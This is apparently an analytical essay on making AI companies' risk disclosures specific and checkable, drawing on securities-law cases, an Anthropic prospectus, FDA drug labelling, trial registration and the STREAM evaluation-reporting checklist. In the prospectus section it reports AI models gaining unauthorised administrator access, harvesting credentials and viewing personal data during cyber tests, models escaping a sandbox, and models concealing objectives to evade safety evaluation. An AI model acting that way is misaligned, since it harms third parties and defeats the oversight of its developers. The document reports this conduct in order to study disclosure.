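In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), investors argued that the bank had kept its share price up with general assurances, such as that it had extensive procedures to deal with conflicts of interest. The Supreme Court accepted as a rule of thumb that a general statement affects a share price less than a specific one on the same question, and told the lower courts to take this into account. The investors eventually lost the right to sue as a group. A company that wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to keep its risk statements vague, even though readers would want specific ones.

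Opinions are harder to deal with, because they can be quite definite and still not be facts. *Omnicare* (2015) concerned a pharmacy company that told investors, when selling shares, that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later sued, alleging that some of the payments were kickbacks. Investors argued that the belief had turned out wrong and was therefore false. The Court rejected that argument, but it set out three ways in which an opinion can still get a company into trouble:

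- The speaker doesn't hold the opinion.
- The sentence contains a fact that is untrue. The Court's example was a company that believes its televisions have the best resolution *because* it uses a patented technology that its competitors lack.
- The company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume.

The last of these matters most for AI companies. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will assume that the company asked a lawyer. If it didn't, or if it knew that the government took the opposite view, the sentence may mislead even if the belief is sincere. But the Court said that a company need not report one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues approved, and that investors must identify the particular facts the company left out.

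Suppose an AI company writes that it believes the catastrophic risk from its new model is low. A later disaster wouldn't prove that belief wrong, since unlikely things happen. But a reader would assume that the company had tested the model it was releasing, not an earlier version, and that its own biology team hadn't rejected the conclusion. Both are facts about the past that an outsider with access to the records could check. *Omnicare* thus gives a way to make a judgement partly checkable without changing it, by examining what the company did before reaching it.

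Lower courts have applied this narrowly. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a drug company had said it was optimistic that regulators would approve a treatment for multiple sclerosis. It did not mention that the regulators had repeatedly criticised its trials because patients knew which drug they were taking. The federal appeals court in New York found no deception, reasoning that sophisticated investors know regulators and drug companies argue about trial design. By that logic, an AI company could perhaps leave out an outside tester's objections, at least if its readers expected testers to object.

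A company can also mislead people with statements that are all true. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished these half-truths from pure omissions. Its example of a pure omission was a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and its example of a half-truth was the child telling them he had dessert. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil for its customers, and an international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened that business. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its reports. When it announced in 2018 that demand for its storage had dropped, its share price fell by about 41%. The Court unanimously held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, even when another rule required the information. They need a statement that the omission made misleading.

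Under this rule alone, a company that publishes no test results in its system card is legally safer than one that reports only a test on which its model did worse than experts and omits another on which the model beat them, even though the first company's readers know less. This is because the selective report is a half-truth, whereas publishing nothing is only silence.

Registration statements are an important exception, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue when one omits a material fact that the rules, including Item 105, required. A company has the least freedom to omit a risk from its S-1, and it usually files only one S-1 before going public.

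### Warning of something that has already happened

Risk factors often say only that something "could" happen. Two cases against technology companies show that such a statement can be challenged as misleading, even one like "a security breach could harm our business", which is true of nearly every company.

In March 2018 Google found a flaw in Google+, its social network, that had exposed private data from users' profiles for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. The next month, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in a quarterly report that its risk factors, where it had described such breaches as possible, had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw in October. A federal appeals court in California ruled in 2021 that investors could sue, because describing a risk as hypothetical can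 mislead people when it has already come true. Alphabet later settled for $350 million before trial.

The same appeals court went further in a 2023 decision about Facebook. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook had warned that improper access to users' data could harm its reputation and business. It had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on a large number of users. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to the business, and that it knew of no such harm when it filed. The court rejected this argument by two votes to one, because Facebook had presented the improper access itself as something that might happen when it already had. The Supreme Court heard arguments in Facebook's appeal in November 2024, then dismissed the case without deciding it.

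The law is therefore unsettled nationally. A federal appeals court in Ohio took nearly the opposite view in 2015, in a case about food safety at the restaurant company Yum! Brands. It reasoned that readers understand risk warnings to be about the future, not the present. But the California court's decisions bind federal trial courts in the western states, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters.

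Lawyers can adapt to these rulings fairly easily by replacing "could be" with "have been and could be", which removes the suggestion that nothing has gone wrong yet. The new wording is more honest, but readers still don't learn what went wrong, when, or how often.

### Forecasts and the safe harbor

In the 1990s, Congress worried that companies had stopped making forecasts for fear of being sued if they were wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave companies a *safe harbor*, a set of conditions under which investors cannot win a private suit. It covers forward-looking statements, which include financial projections and management's plans and objectives for future operations. A company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make events turn out differently. It is also protected if investors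 can't prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false.

Securities law favors specific wording. Several courts have held that boilerplate doesn't count as meaningful caution, and that a warning must address the particular forecast. A company also can't protect itself by warning that a problem might occur when it knows the problem already has. In practice, though, Cazier and colleagues' results suggest that long, fairly standard warnings often give companies enough protection.

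A public AI company's safety promises could plausibly qualify for the protection that securities law gives to statements about the future. That protection could cover "We will repeat this test every three months," which is a plan for future operations, but not "We repeated this test in March," which is a past fact, or a description of a filter that is running now. When a sentence mixes plans with past or present facts, courts have often protected only the part about the future. This gives companies a reason to describe safeguards as goals, so it helps readers to check the verb tense.

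The 1995 act's safe harbor excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. IPO buyers have no history of public reports to judge the company's forecasts against, and the sellers have an unusually strong motive to be optimistic. Anthropic therefore had no statutory safe harbor for the forecasts in its S-1, though it can qualify for one in the regular reports it files as a public company. It could still rely on "bespeaks caution", an older doctrine developed by judges, under which sufficiently specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. The safe harbor also doesn't bind the SEC, which can bring its own cases.

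### Whether readers learn more from specific warnings

In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) tested whether better-worded warnings make a difference to anyone other than judges. They used software to find seven kinds of specific item in the risk sections of US companies' annual reports: the names of people, places and organisations, sums of money, percentages, dates and times. They scored each section by dividing the number of these items by the number of words. A company that named its main supplier and gave the share of parts it bought from that supplier would score higher than one that wrote about "dependence on third parties".

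Share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk sections, which suggests that investors learned something from those sections. Analysts, who research companies for investors, were also better at assessing a company's underlying risks when its risk section was more specific.

This automatic count is a crude measure. Of the two invented statements about one week's biological tests, the vague one about "strong safeguards" scores zero. The longer one begins with 26 words on when the company tested version 2.1 and how many questions it used. The software would probably find two dates in those 26 words, for a score of about 8%. It would not count the version number or the 200 questions, because neither is a date, a percentage or a sum of money. Yet a sentence that named a sum of money, a place and a date would score well even if those details said little about risk.

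The study also can't show that specific wording caused the reactions. Hope, Hu and Lu adjusted for many differences between companies, but the companies didn't choose their wording at random. For example, a company that has just lost its main supplier has more specific details to report, and its share price might have moved regardless of the wording.

Other studies give mixed evidence on how informative risk sections are. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them and that investors took account of what they wrote. This is evidence that the sections aren't pure boilerplate. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that markets responded to unexpected warnings about difficulty raising money before the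 2008 financial crisis, but responded less afterwards. Beatty and colleagues thought that companies afraid of lawsuits had started listing risks that didn't matter much, which made new warnings less informative. This doesn't contradict Hope, Hu and Lu, who compared more and less specific sections, but it suggests that generic warnings can obscure useful ones.

None of this research concerns catastrophic risk. Investors find out within a few years whether a warning about a supplier was useful, and researchers can use market prices to measure what investors learned from it. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a system card improved its readers' understanding of a risk that has never occurred.

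### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta. Reading Anthropic's at a normal speed would take nearly five hours. Their length alone doesn't make them vague, since a company with unusual risks has more to explain.

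The same filing also contains exact claims. In an amended version of 2 November, Anthropic reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the nine months to 30 September, according to a CNBC article quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Accounting rules define revenue, and outside auditors check companies' annual accounts against those rules. No similar rules or audits exist for the risk factors. The SEC doesn't vouch for them either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

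The most widely quoted warning in Anthropic's SEC filing is that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic wrote that concerns about such risks "have been raised" inside the company and by researchers, regulators and others (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). This is certainly true, but it would be true whether the danger was large or negligible. Mowshowitz complained that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger to sound like a normal business (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much more definite elsewhere, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). That number is no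 easier to verify, but it commits Amodei to a view.

Other warnings acknowledge that something has already happened but give few details. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which is the wording that the Alphabet and Facebook decisions encourage. The first half is a factual admission, but it would be hard to refute because a single jailbreak at any time makes it true, and an investor can't tell from it whether there was one or ten thousand.

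Some of the general warnings are still informative. Nolan reports that Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". That matters to anyone who relies on the company's risk reports. A specific version might give, for each recent model, the share of safety tests in which the model showed signs of recognising the test. The prospectus also contains a warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning is close to checkable, since one could ask insurers what they would cover.

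The disclosure about unauthorised access is more specific. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one incident a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed an individual's personal information. The organisation that owned the system could confirm or deny each of these steps.

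A specific claim can be wrong and then get corrected, as happened when Anthropic's count of incidents rose from three to four. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. This prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported three incidents at three organisations. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

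Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, as it explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. All four came from tests built by one outside partner. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the system.

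Because Anthropic's July account gave a specific number, staff who found another case knew the account was wrong. If it had said only that "our models may on occasion act outside their intended environment", the new case would not have required a correction. Sharing records with an outsider also seems to have helped, although Anthropic's own staff noticed the gap.

A reader could still miss the limits of this count. Anthropic says its assessment doesn't cover an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The count is of incidents, while Mills's account of the prospectus gives a number of models, so the two numbers may differ. The phrase "nothing as serious" depends on how the company ranks severity. Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks is only as strong as its search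 for such evidence.

It is hard to tell how much securities law contributed to this candour. Anthropic had published the incidents months before it filed, so it could hardly have omitted them. But the rulings on hypothetical risks would have made it legally risky to warn investors that its models *could* gain unauthorised access without mentioning that they already had. OpenAI will face the same problem with the Hugging Face incident. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI* that OpenAI has filed for an IPO, which observers now expect in 2027. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Once OpenAI's prospectus is public, readers can compare how companies describe similar events under the same rule.

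For anyone other than an investor, a more serious objection is that the prospectus presents job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power as risks to Anthropic (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). It even lists the company's public statements about AI risk as a hazard, because they "may be used against us in litigation". Chakravorti, a business school dean at Tufts University, proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how the products could harm everyone else. On human oversight, for example, Anthropic would have to say who checks the AI's work, and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

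Chakravorti supports the argument with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam, and lists harms that the prospectus omits. Some of these harms are weak grounds for criticising Anthropic. He doesn't connect the company's products to the Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, or to the Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on AI. His underlying complaint is correct, but it applies more to the law than to Anthropic. Item 105 covers what makes an investment risky, and the calculation for the imaginary $500 billion company shows how little of a catastrophe's harm investment risk can reflect.

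As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It must also report periodically on how it has served those interests and that purpose. Chakravorti complains that its disclosures under this duty describe effort rather than results. A Public Risk Statement could have the same flaw unless somebody specified which results it had to contain, because writing for a wider audience does not in itself make a company's statements more precise.

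## How does a drug label turn trial evidence into short factual statements?

Every prescription drug in the United States comes with a label, many pages of instructions and data for doctors. The drug company writes the label to a specification set by others, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines may be sold, checks the wording against the company's trials. This makes a label much easier to check than a system card or a list of risk factors. Labels still often omit how well a drug works, and they are only as good as the trial results behind them. AI companies could copy much of the format, but they have no equivalent of its most valuable part, counts of what happened to patients.

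### The parts of a label

FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) set the current label format. The label has up to 17 numbered sections in a fixed order, so a doctor looking for side effects can always turn to section 6. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) specifies what goes in each section (title 21, section 201.57).

The first section gives the drug's *indications*, which are the conditions it treats and the patients it is for. For most drugs, the company may list only uses for which it has substantial evidence from "adequate and well-controlled studies", and it can't hint at other uses elsewhere in the label. If many people believe a drug works for something but most of the evidence suggests it doesn't, FDA can make the company say so in the label.

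When a drug can kill or seriously injure people, the FDA may require a boxed warning. The company must summarise the warning at the front of the label in no more than 20 lines. The warning ordinarily rests on data from patients, but if there are no such data, serious harm to animals can be enough.

*Contraindications* are situations in which nobody should take the drug, because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The company must list "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities", and if it knows of none, it must print "None". This is a checkable claim, because a single such hazard in the company's files would refute it. When a system card doesn't mention a danger, the developer hasn't made any claim about it that could be checked.

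The section on adverse reactions has the most numbers. For side effects seen in trials, the company has to give the rate among patients who took the drug and, where it can, the rate among those who took a placebo or another treatment. It also has to state how many people took the drug and for how long. The number of people matters most when nothing happened. If a reaction strikes 1% of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among 300 of them is

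$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05,$$

so a clean record in 300 patients only makes a rate above 1% unlikely. A clean record in 30,000 does the same for a rate of 1 in 10,000. "We observed no serious reactions" could mean either.

Companies must list side effects seen in trials separately from those that doctors and patients report after the drug goes on sale. Nobody knows how many cases went unreported, so companies can't calculate a reliable rate from those reports. Choosing what to list also takes some judgement, because companies include only events that they have some basis to think the drug caused.

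Section 14 covers the clinical studies. In its guidance, the FDA asks for concise summaries of the trials that showed the drug works, not of every study. Each summary should cover who took part, how the trial was designed and its *endpoint*, the outcome it measured.

A smaller rule, on breastfeeding, may be the most useful one for AI companies. If a drug company tested breast milk for the drug and found none, it must state the limits of the test. "We did not detect it" means little unless the reader knows the smallest amount the test could detect. Similarly, if an AI company reports that testers did not find a dangerous ability, the reader needs to know how they looked for it, because weak prompts and a single attempt could miss it.

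### Tracing one sentence to its trials

Abilify (aripiprazole) is an antipsychotic that the FDA also approved as an add-on for people whose depression persists on an antidepressant alone. Its 2012 label stated that the drug "was superior to placebo in reducing mean MADRS total scores". MADRS is a 60-point scale on which a higher score means worse depression.

*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) traces that sentence to two identical six-week trials, in which researchers randomly assigned patients to add either Abilify or a placebo to their antidepressant. FDA had published its review of both trials, including the results. Patients on Abilify improved by 3 points more on average than those on the placebo, and an extra 11% of them had what the trials defined as a clinically important response. About 25% developed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, compared with 4% on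 the placebo.

The label's sentence is therefore true, and anyone can confirm it in a few hours. But it would also have been true if the difference had been 20 points, so a doctor couldn't learn from it whether the drug was worth the restlessness. The omission followed FDA guidance, which recommended giving less detail when a score doesn't translate readily into everyday practice, and used a depression scale as an example. Schwartz and Woloshin argue that this makes matters worse, and they are surely right, since a reader who doesn't know a scale needs more help with it. An AI company that reports only that its model "scored below experts" on a biology test also leaves out the size of the difference.

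FDA's own reviewers are told which evidence supports each statement in a label. Under another rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a company applying for approval must submit its proposed label with notes pointing to the evidence for "each statement in the labeling" and explain why it left out any standard section. The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal regulations. These notes come close to a *claim register*, a table that lists each factual claim in a disclosure with its evidence, date, responsible person and the finding that would refute it. However, the notes do not name a refuting finding, and doctors receive the label without them.

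### What the regulator adds

FDA specialists in medicine, statistics and other fields spend up to a year reviewing an application, which usually includes at least two large randomised trials. The company can't sell the drug until the agency approves the label. If the label is false or misleading "in any particular", the drug is legally misbranded and the company may not ship it.

The current labeling rules, eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug*, also forbid a promotional tone. An FDA reviewer can have puffery such as "highly disciplined" deleted from a label, although securities law tolerates it.

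After approval, the company must update the label when new information makes it inaccurate. It must also add a warning about a significant hazard as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes it, without waiting for proof. This standard is sensible in any field where a hazard can be proven only after people have been hurt.

Even so, doctors often don't learn what worried the reviewers. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA's own reviewers had considered important. Schwartz and Woloshin give examples from other labels. The label for Zometa, a drug for dangerously high calcium levels in cancer patients, warned that an unapproved double dose damages the kidneys, but it omitted that 33% of patients on that dose had died in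 the trials, against 19% on the approved one. FDA's medical and statistical reviewers had both recommended against approving a stronger version of the dementia drug Aricept, but its label omitted this.

Outsiders know about these omissions because FDA publishes its reviews. The reviews run to hundreds of pages and few doctors read them, but a determined critic can use them to compare the short statement with the full evidence. A reader of a system card usually has only the company's summary.

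### Whether readers use the numbers

Schwartz and Woloshin designed the Drug Facts Box to supply what labels and advertisements leave out. The one-page table shows how often each good and bad outcome occurred with the drug and without it. The FDA doubted whether consumers would understand the data, so the researchers and their colleagues tested whether they could.

Two randomised trials published in 2009 recruited adults aged 35 to 70 by dialling random telephone numbers. Everyone saw advertisements for two drugs with invented names but real data. One group got a facts box with each advertisement, and the other got the standard page of risks and side effects. Participants answered questions by post.

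In the first trial, 231 people chose between two heartburn drugs, one clearly better than the other. HealthDay News reported that 68% of those who saw the boxes chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who didn't. According to Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, 70% of those who saw the boxes recognised that one drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the others. This is unsurprising, since the others had no data on how well either drug worked.

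In the second trial, which was about preventing heart attacks, 72% of people with the box correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk, compared with 9% of people without it. Of those without the box, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more. The health website The Doctor Will See You Now reports 219 participants, but the registry entry that Veeva reproduces lists 260, so about one person in six may not have returned answers. The gap would still have been large if all the missing people had been in the box group and answered wrongly.

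Two later trials, each with 2,944 people, tested details of the design. One added a short explanation that a drug can improve a *surrogate outcome*, such as cholesterol, without improving what patients care about. With the explanation, 71% of people chose a drug shown to reduce heart attacks over one shown only to lower cholesterol, compared with 59% without it. A similar note about how little anyone knows about new drugs raised the share choosing an equally effective older drug from 34% to 53%. These effects are smaller than in the 2009 trials, but they may matter more for AI, because nearly all dangerous-capability evaluations measure surrogates.

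The studies are limited because people chose between imaginary products on paper, without a doctor, and each question had a right answer. Schwartz and Woloshin also had an interest in the result, since they held shares in Informulary, a company they had founded. Still, the trials show fairly convincingly that ordinary people can use a small table of numbers, and that they guess badly without one. An FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended the box, and Congress told the agency to consider it. In 2013 FDA said it needed three to five more years to decide. Wang and colleagues, who include Woloshin, were still arguing for such formats in July 2026.

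### Choosing the outcome before seeing the results

A facts box can't help if the company has picked the most flattering results to put in it. Trial registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers list the outcomes they plan to measure in a public, time-stamped registry before the trial begins. The main one is the *primary outcome*, and the rest are secondary.

Suppose that a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If researchers measure 14 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks like a success is

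$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51.$$

They could then publish that outcome as though the trial had been designed to test it, and every number in the article would be correct. Outcomes in real trials tend to be correlated, which usually lowers the chance, but a trial could realistically have 14.

It is close to the average that Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) found in *COMPare*, which tested whether registration works. For all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, they compared the outcomes in each article with those its researchers had specified in advance. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, guidelines that require researchers to report every planned outcome and declare any changes. The team counted a changed outcome as correct if the researchers had declared it.

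Authors reported 76% of the primary outcomes correctly and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial. In all, 58 of the 67 trials broke the guidelines in some way. That figure overstates the problem, because one missing minor outcome was enough to count, and only 13 trials left out a primary outcome altogether. The team didn't judge whether any of the changes would have misled doctors.

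Goldacre and colleagues then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, and the *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days.

The team posted all its working online, and readers who checked it found two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. The error rate could be this low because the team only had to compare two documents, not assess anyone's medical judgement. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. Registration had made the claims checkable, but no one at the journals consistently checked them.

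### Vioxx

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) from May 1999 to September 2004, and more than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. Its selling point was being gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Merck tested this in the VIGOR trial by giving 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Vioxx roughly halved the number of serious gut problems, as *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts, but patients taking it had more heart attacks.

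The 2000 journal article on the VIGOR trial was based on 17 heart attacks with Vioxx and 4 with naproxen. *Relato seletivo de reações adversas renais relacionadas aos inibidores seletivos da ciclo-oxigenase-2* describes the notice of concern that the journal's editors later issued. Three more heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group, had been missing from the data the journal received. The researchers replied that these happened after the cutoff date for counting heart problems. The trial kept counting gut problems, where Vioxx looked good, for about another month.

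The 17 heart attacks were alarming, but the paper suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, as aspirin does. The two groups were about the same size, so if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented 16 of the 20 heart attacks expected in its group, or 80%. Aspirin prevents a far smaller share, but the trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule out this explanation.

Merck's report of another trial, ADVANTAGE, omitted some participants' deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* says the report's first author later stated that Merck had run the trial and written the first draft, and that he had relied on the heart data the company gave him.

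Concealment was only part of the failure. The FDA had the fuller VIGOR data and wrote two reports on the heart risk in February 2001. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the agency to demand another safety trial, but it only required Merck to add precautions to the label. These precautions appeared in 2002. Reports from doctors were no quicker to reveal the risk, perhaps because heart attacks are common and few doctors would suspect a painkiller. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that the link crossed the usual warning threshold in the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

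A placebo-controlled trial settled whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck was testing whether the drug prevented growths in the colon, and found about 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate that Vioxx caused up to 120,000 cardiovascular events in the United States, many of them fatal.

Registering the cutoff dates would have let outsiders ask about them at once. But a regulator still took years to act, even though it had the data, legal power over the label and a duty not to wait for proof, so a well-designed disclosure rule isn't enough if the people enforcing it hesitate.

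### What carries over to AI

The tablet in the pharmacy has the same composition as the one in the trial, but a released AI model may differ from the one the company tested, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Even so, drug companies must list recent major changes at the front of the label, with the month and the number of the section affected, and keep each one there for at least a year. AI companies could adopt the same rule now, though they would have to revise the list far more often.

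People also use models in ways their developers didn't foresee. Drugs have a similar problem, because doctors often prescribe them for unapproved uses, and FDA can require a warning about an unapproved use that is common and dangerous. But patients don't try to make a drug more toxic, the way attackers try to get past a model's safeguards. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested.

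The hardest difference between drug labels and AI risk disclosures is that the AI catastrophes haven't happened, so a company can't give a rate for the harm itself. The rule on contraindications excludes theoretical possibilities, and an AI company that had to follow it would have to delete most of the important risks. The company has to rely on surrogates, such as a model's score on questions about laboratory work.

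Medicine's experience with surrogates, measures used to predict real benefit, is not encouraging. FDA sometimes approves a drug early on the basis of a surrogate and asks for proof of real benefit later. Wang and colleagues report that later trials found the drug ineffective for about a quarter of the cancer uses approved this way between 2012 and 2020. Makena, approved this way in 2011 to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market until 2023, although a later trial found that it did not meaningfully reduce premature births. A similar trial of whether an AI model leads to a pandemic would be unethical, but researchers can test steps along the way, such as whether novices do better in a laboratory with the model's help.

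The rules on pregnancy offer a better template because drug companies, like AI companies, often have no human data on the risk. When they have none, they must say so and then describe what happened in animals, including the species, the timing and how the doses compare with human ones. They must also disclose if the studies fall short of current standards. An AI company could similarly write: "Nobody has measured whether this model helps people make a pathogen. It answered 71 of 200 laboratory questions correctly, and we don't know how well that score predicts success in a laboratory." Both sentences are checkable, and a reader wouldn't mistake the score for a measure of the danger.

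Registration can be applied to AI almost unchanged, since it requires neither a fixed product nor a measured harm. Before running any tests, a company could file the tests, the cutoffs and the results it would consider worrying with a time-stamped registry, and keep the dangerous details sealed. McCaslin and colleagues, who cite Vioxx as a warning, already ask AI companies whether they registered in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong.

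FDA has to approve a drug's label before the drug goes on sale, but no American agency has to approve a system card before a model does. Without enforcement, an AI label would be in much the same position as CONSORT, which all five of those journals had endorsed.

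## How should the result of a dangerous-capability test be reported?

A test score means little unless the reader knows what the test measured, how hard the testers tried to get the model to score well, how well people do on the same test, and which score would have worried the company. No regulator sets rules for reporting these results the way the FDA does for drug trials, but companies can follow STREAM, the voluntary checklist from the 2025 comparison of three system cards. Even a perfectly reported test shows only what a model did on certain tasks under certain conditions.

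### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so normally no more than 23 apply to a single test. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. The information has to be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for experts' scores that appear only in the academic paper that introduced the test.

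A company doesn't lose points for withholding dangerous details if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a *third-party attestation*. This is a signed statement in which the party confirms that it saw the withheld evidence and describes what the evidence showed.

The criteria on *threat relevance* cover who might misuse the model, what their goal would be, and which of the model's abilities would help them. One of the paper's invented examples is a small group with at most undergraduate science training and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The company must also publish a sample question and answer, with the dangerous parts redacted, and state which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks the ability. Without these details, a reader can't judge how relevant the test is to an attack. For example, a model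 might do badly on genetics trivia but be very good at working out why a virus isn't growing.

Nine criteria, the most of any group, cover *test construction and grading*. They include the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key, and how often graders agreed. If these are missing, readers can't tell how accurately the score measures the model's answers. Answer keys can contain mistakes, and automated graders sometimes favour models from their own family. The number of questions matters too. If a model gets half of 33 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about

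$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{33}} \approx 0.17,$$

or 17 percentage points either way. With 200 questions it would be about 7 points.

For *elicitation*, the company has to identify the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and time limits it used. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused to answer, or that the testers didn't try very hard. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards, because turning them off doesn't always produce the highest score. They note that in two tests in an OpenAI system card, the version with safeguards scored higher, perhaps because the extra training that stopped the other version from refusing also made it less capable.

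Under the *model performance* criteria, a company should report the average or best score, whichever represents the results better, along with the uncertainty, the number of runs, and any results under other conditions. In the paper's invented example, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but 63.7% with better supporting software, more time and the best of five answers. Experts average 62%. A company that published only the standard result could truthfully report that its model scored well below experts, but readers couldn't judge how much that depended on the setup.

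*Baselines* are the scores the company compares the model's scores with, preferably from human experts. Readers need to know how many people took the test, what they were expert in, how long they had, and whether they were paid to do well. Experts who don't try hard make the model look more dangerous than it is. If there is no human baseline, the company has to explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing a model only with other models is risky, because each release can look like a small step up from the last even after the scores have become alarming.

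The *interpretation* criteria cover how the company got from its results to its conclusion. The company has to state what evidence would have changed that conclusion, how it expects performance to improve over the next few months, how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether any of them disagreed. Without this, a reader can see the scores but can't judge whether the conclusion follows from them or whether the safety team had enough time to consider them. McCaslin and colleagues cite press reports of past releases in which testers had only hours or days.

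### A good report of a bad test

STREAM grades only how well a test is reported. A company could give its model a single attempt at ten poorly chosen questions, without any tools, and still get full marks if it described all of this and explained its reasoning. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if the test and the risk assessment are "highly flawed", and they warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. A high grade means that outside experts have enough information to criticise the test, but this helps only if some of them use it.

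The standard is also limited to benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, though McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or to AI that improves itself. They included preliminary advice on *uplift studies*, which compare how well people do a task with and without help from a model. For example, a company should report whether it trained participants to use the AI and how it stopped the comparison group from using AI at home.

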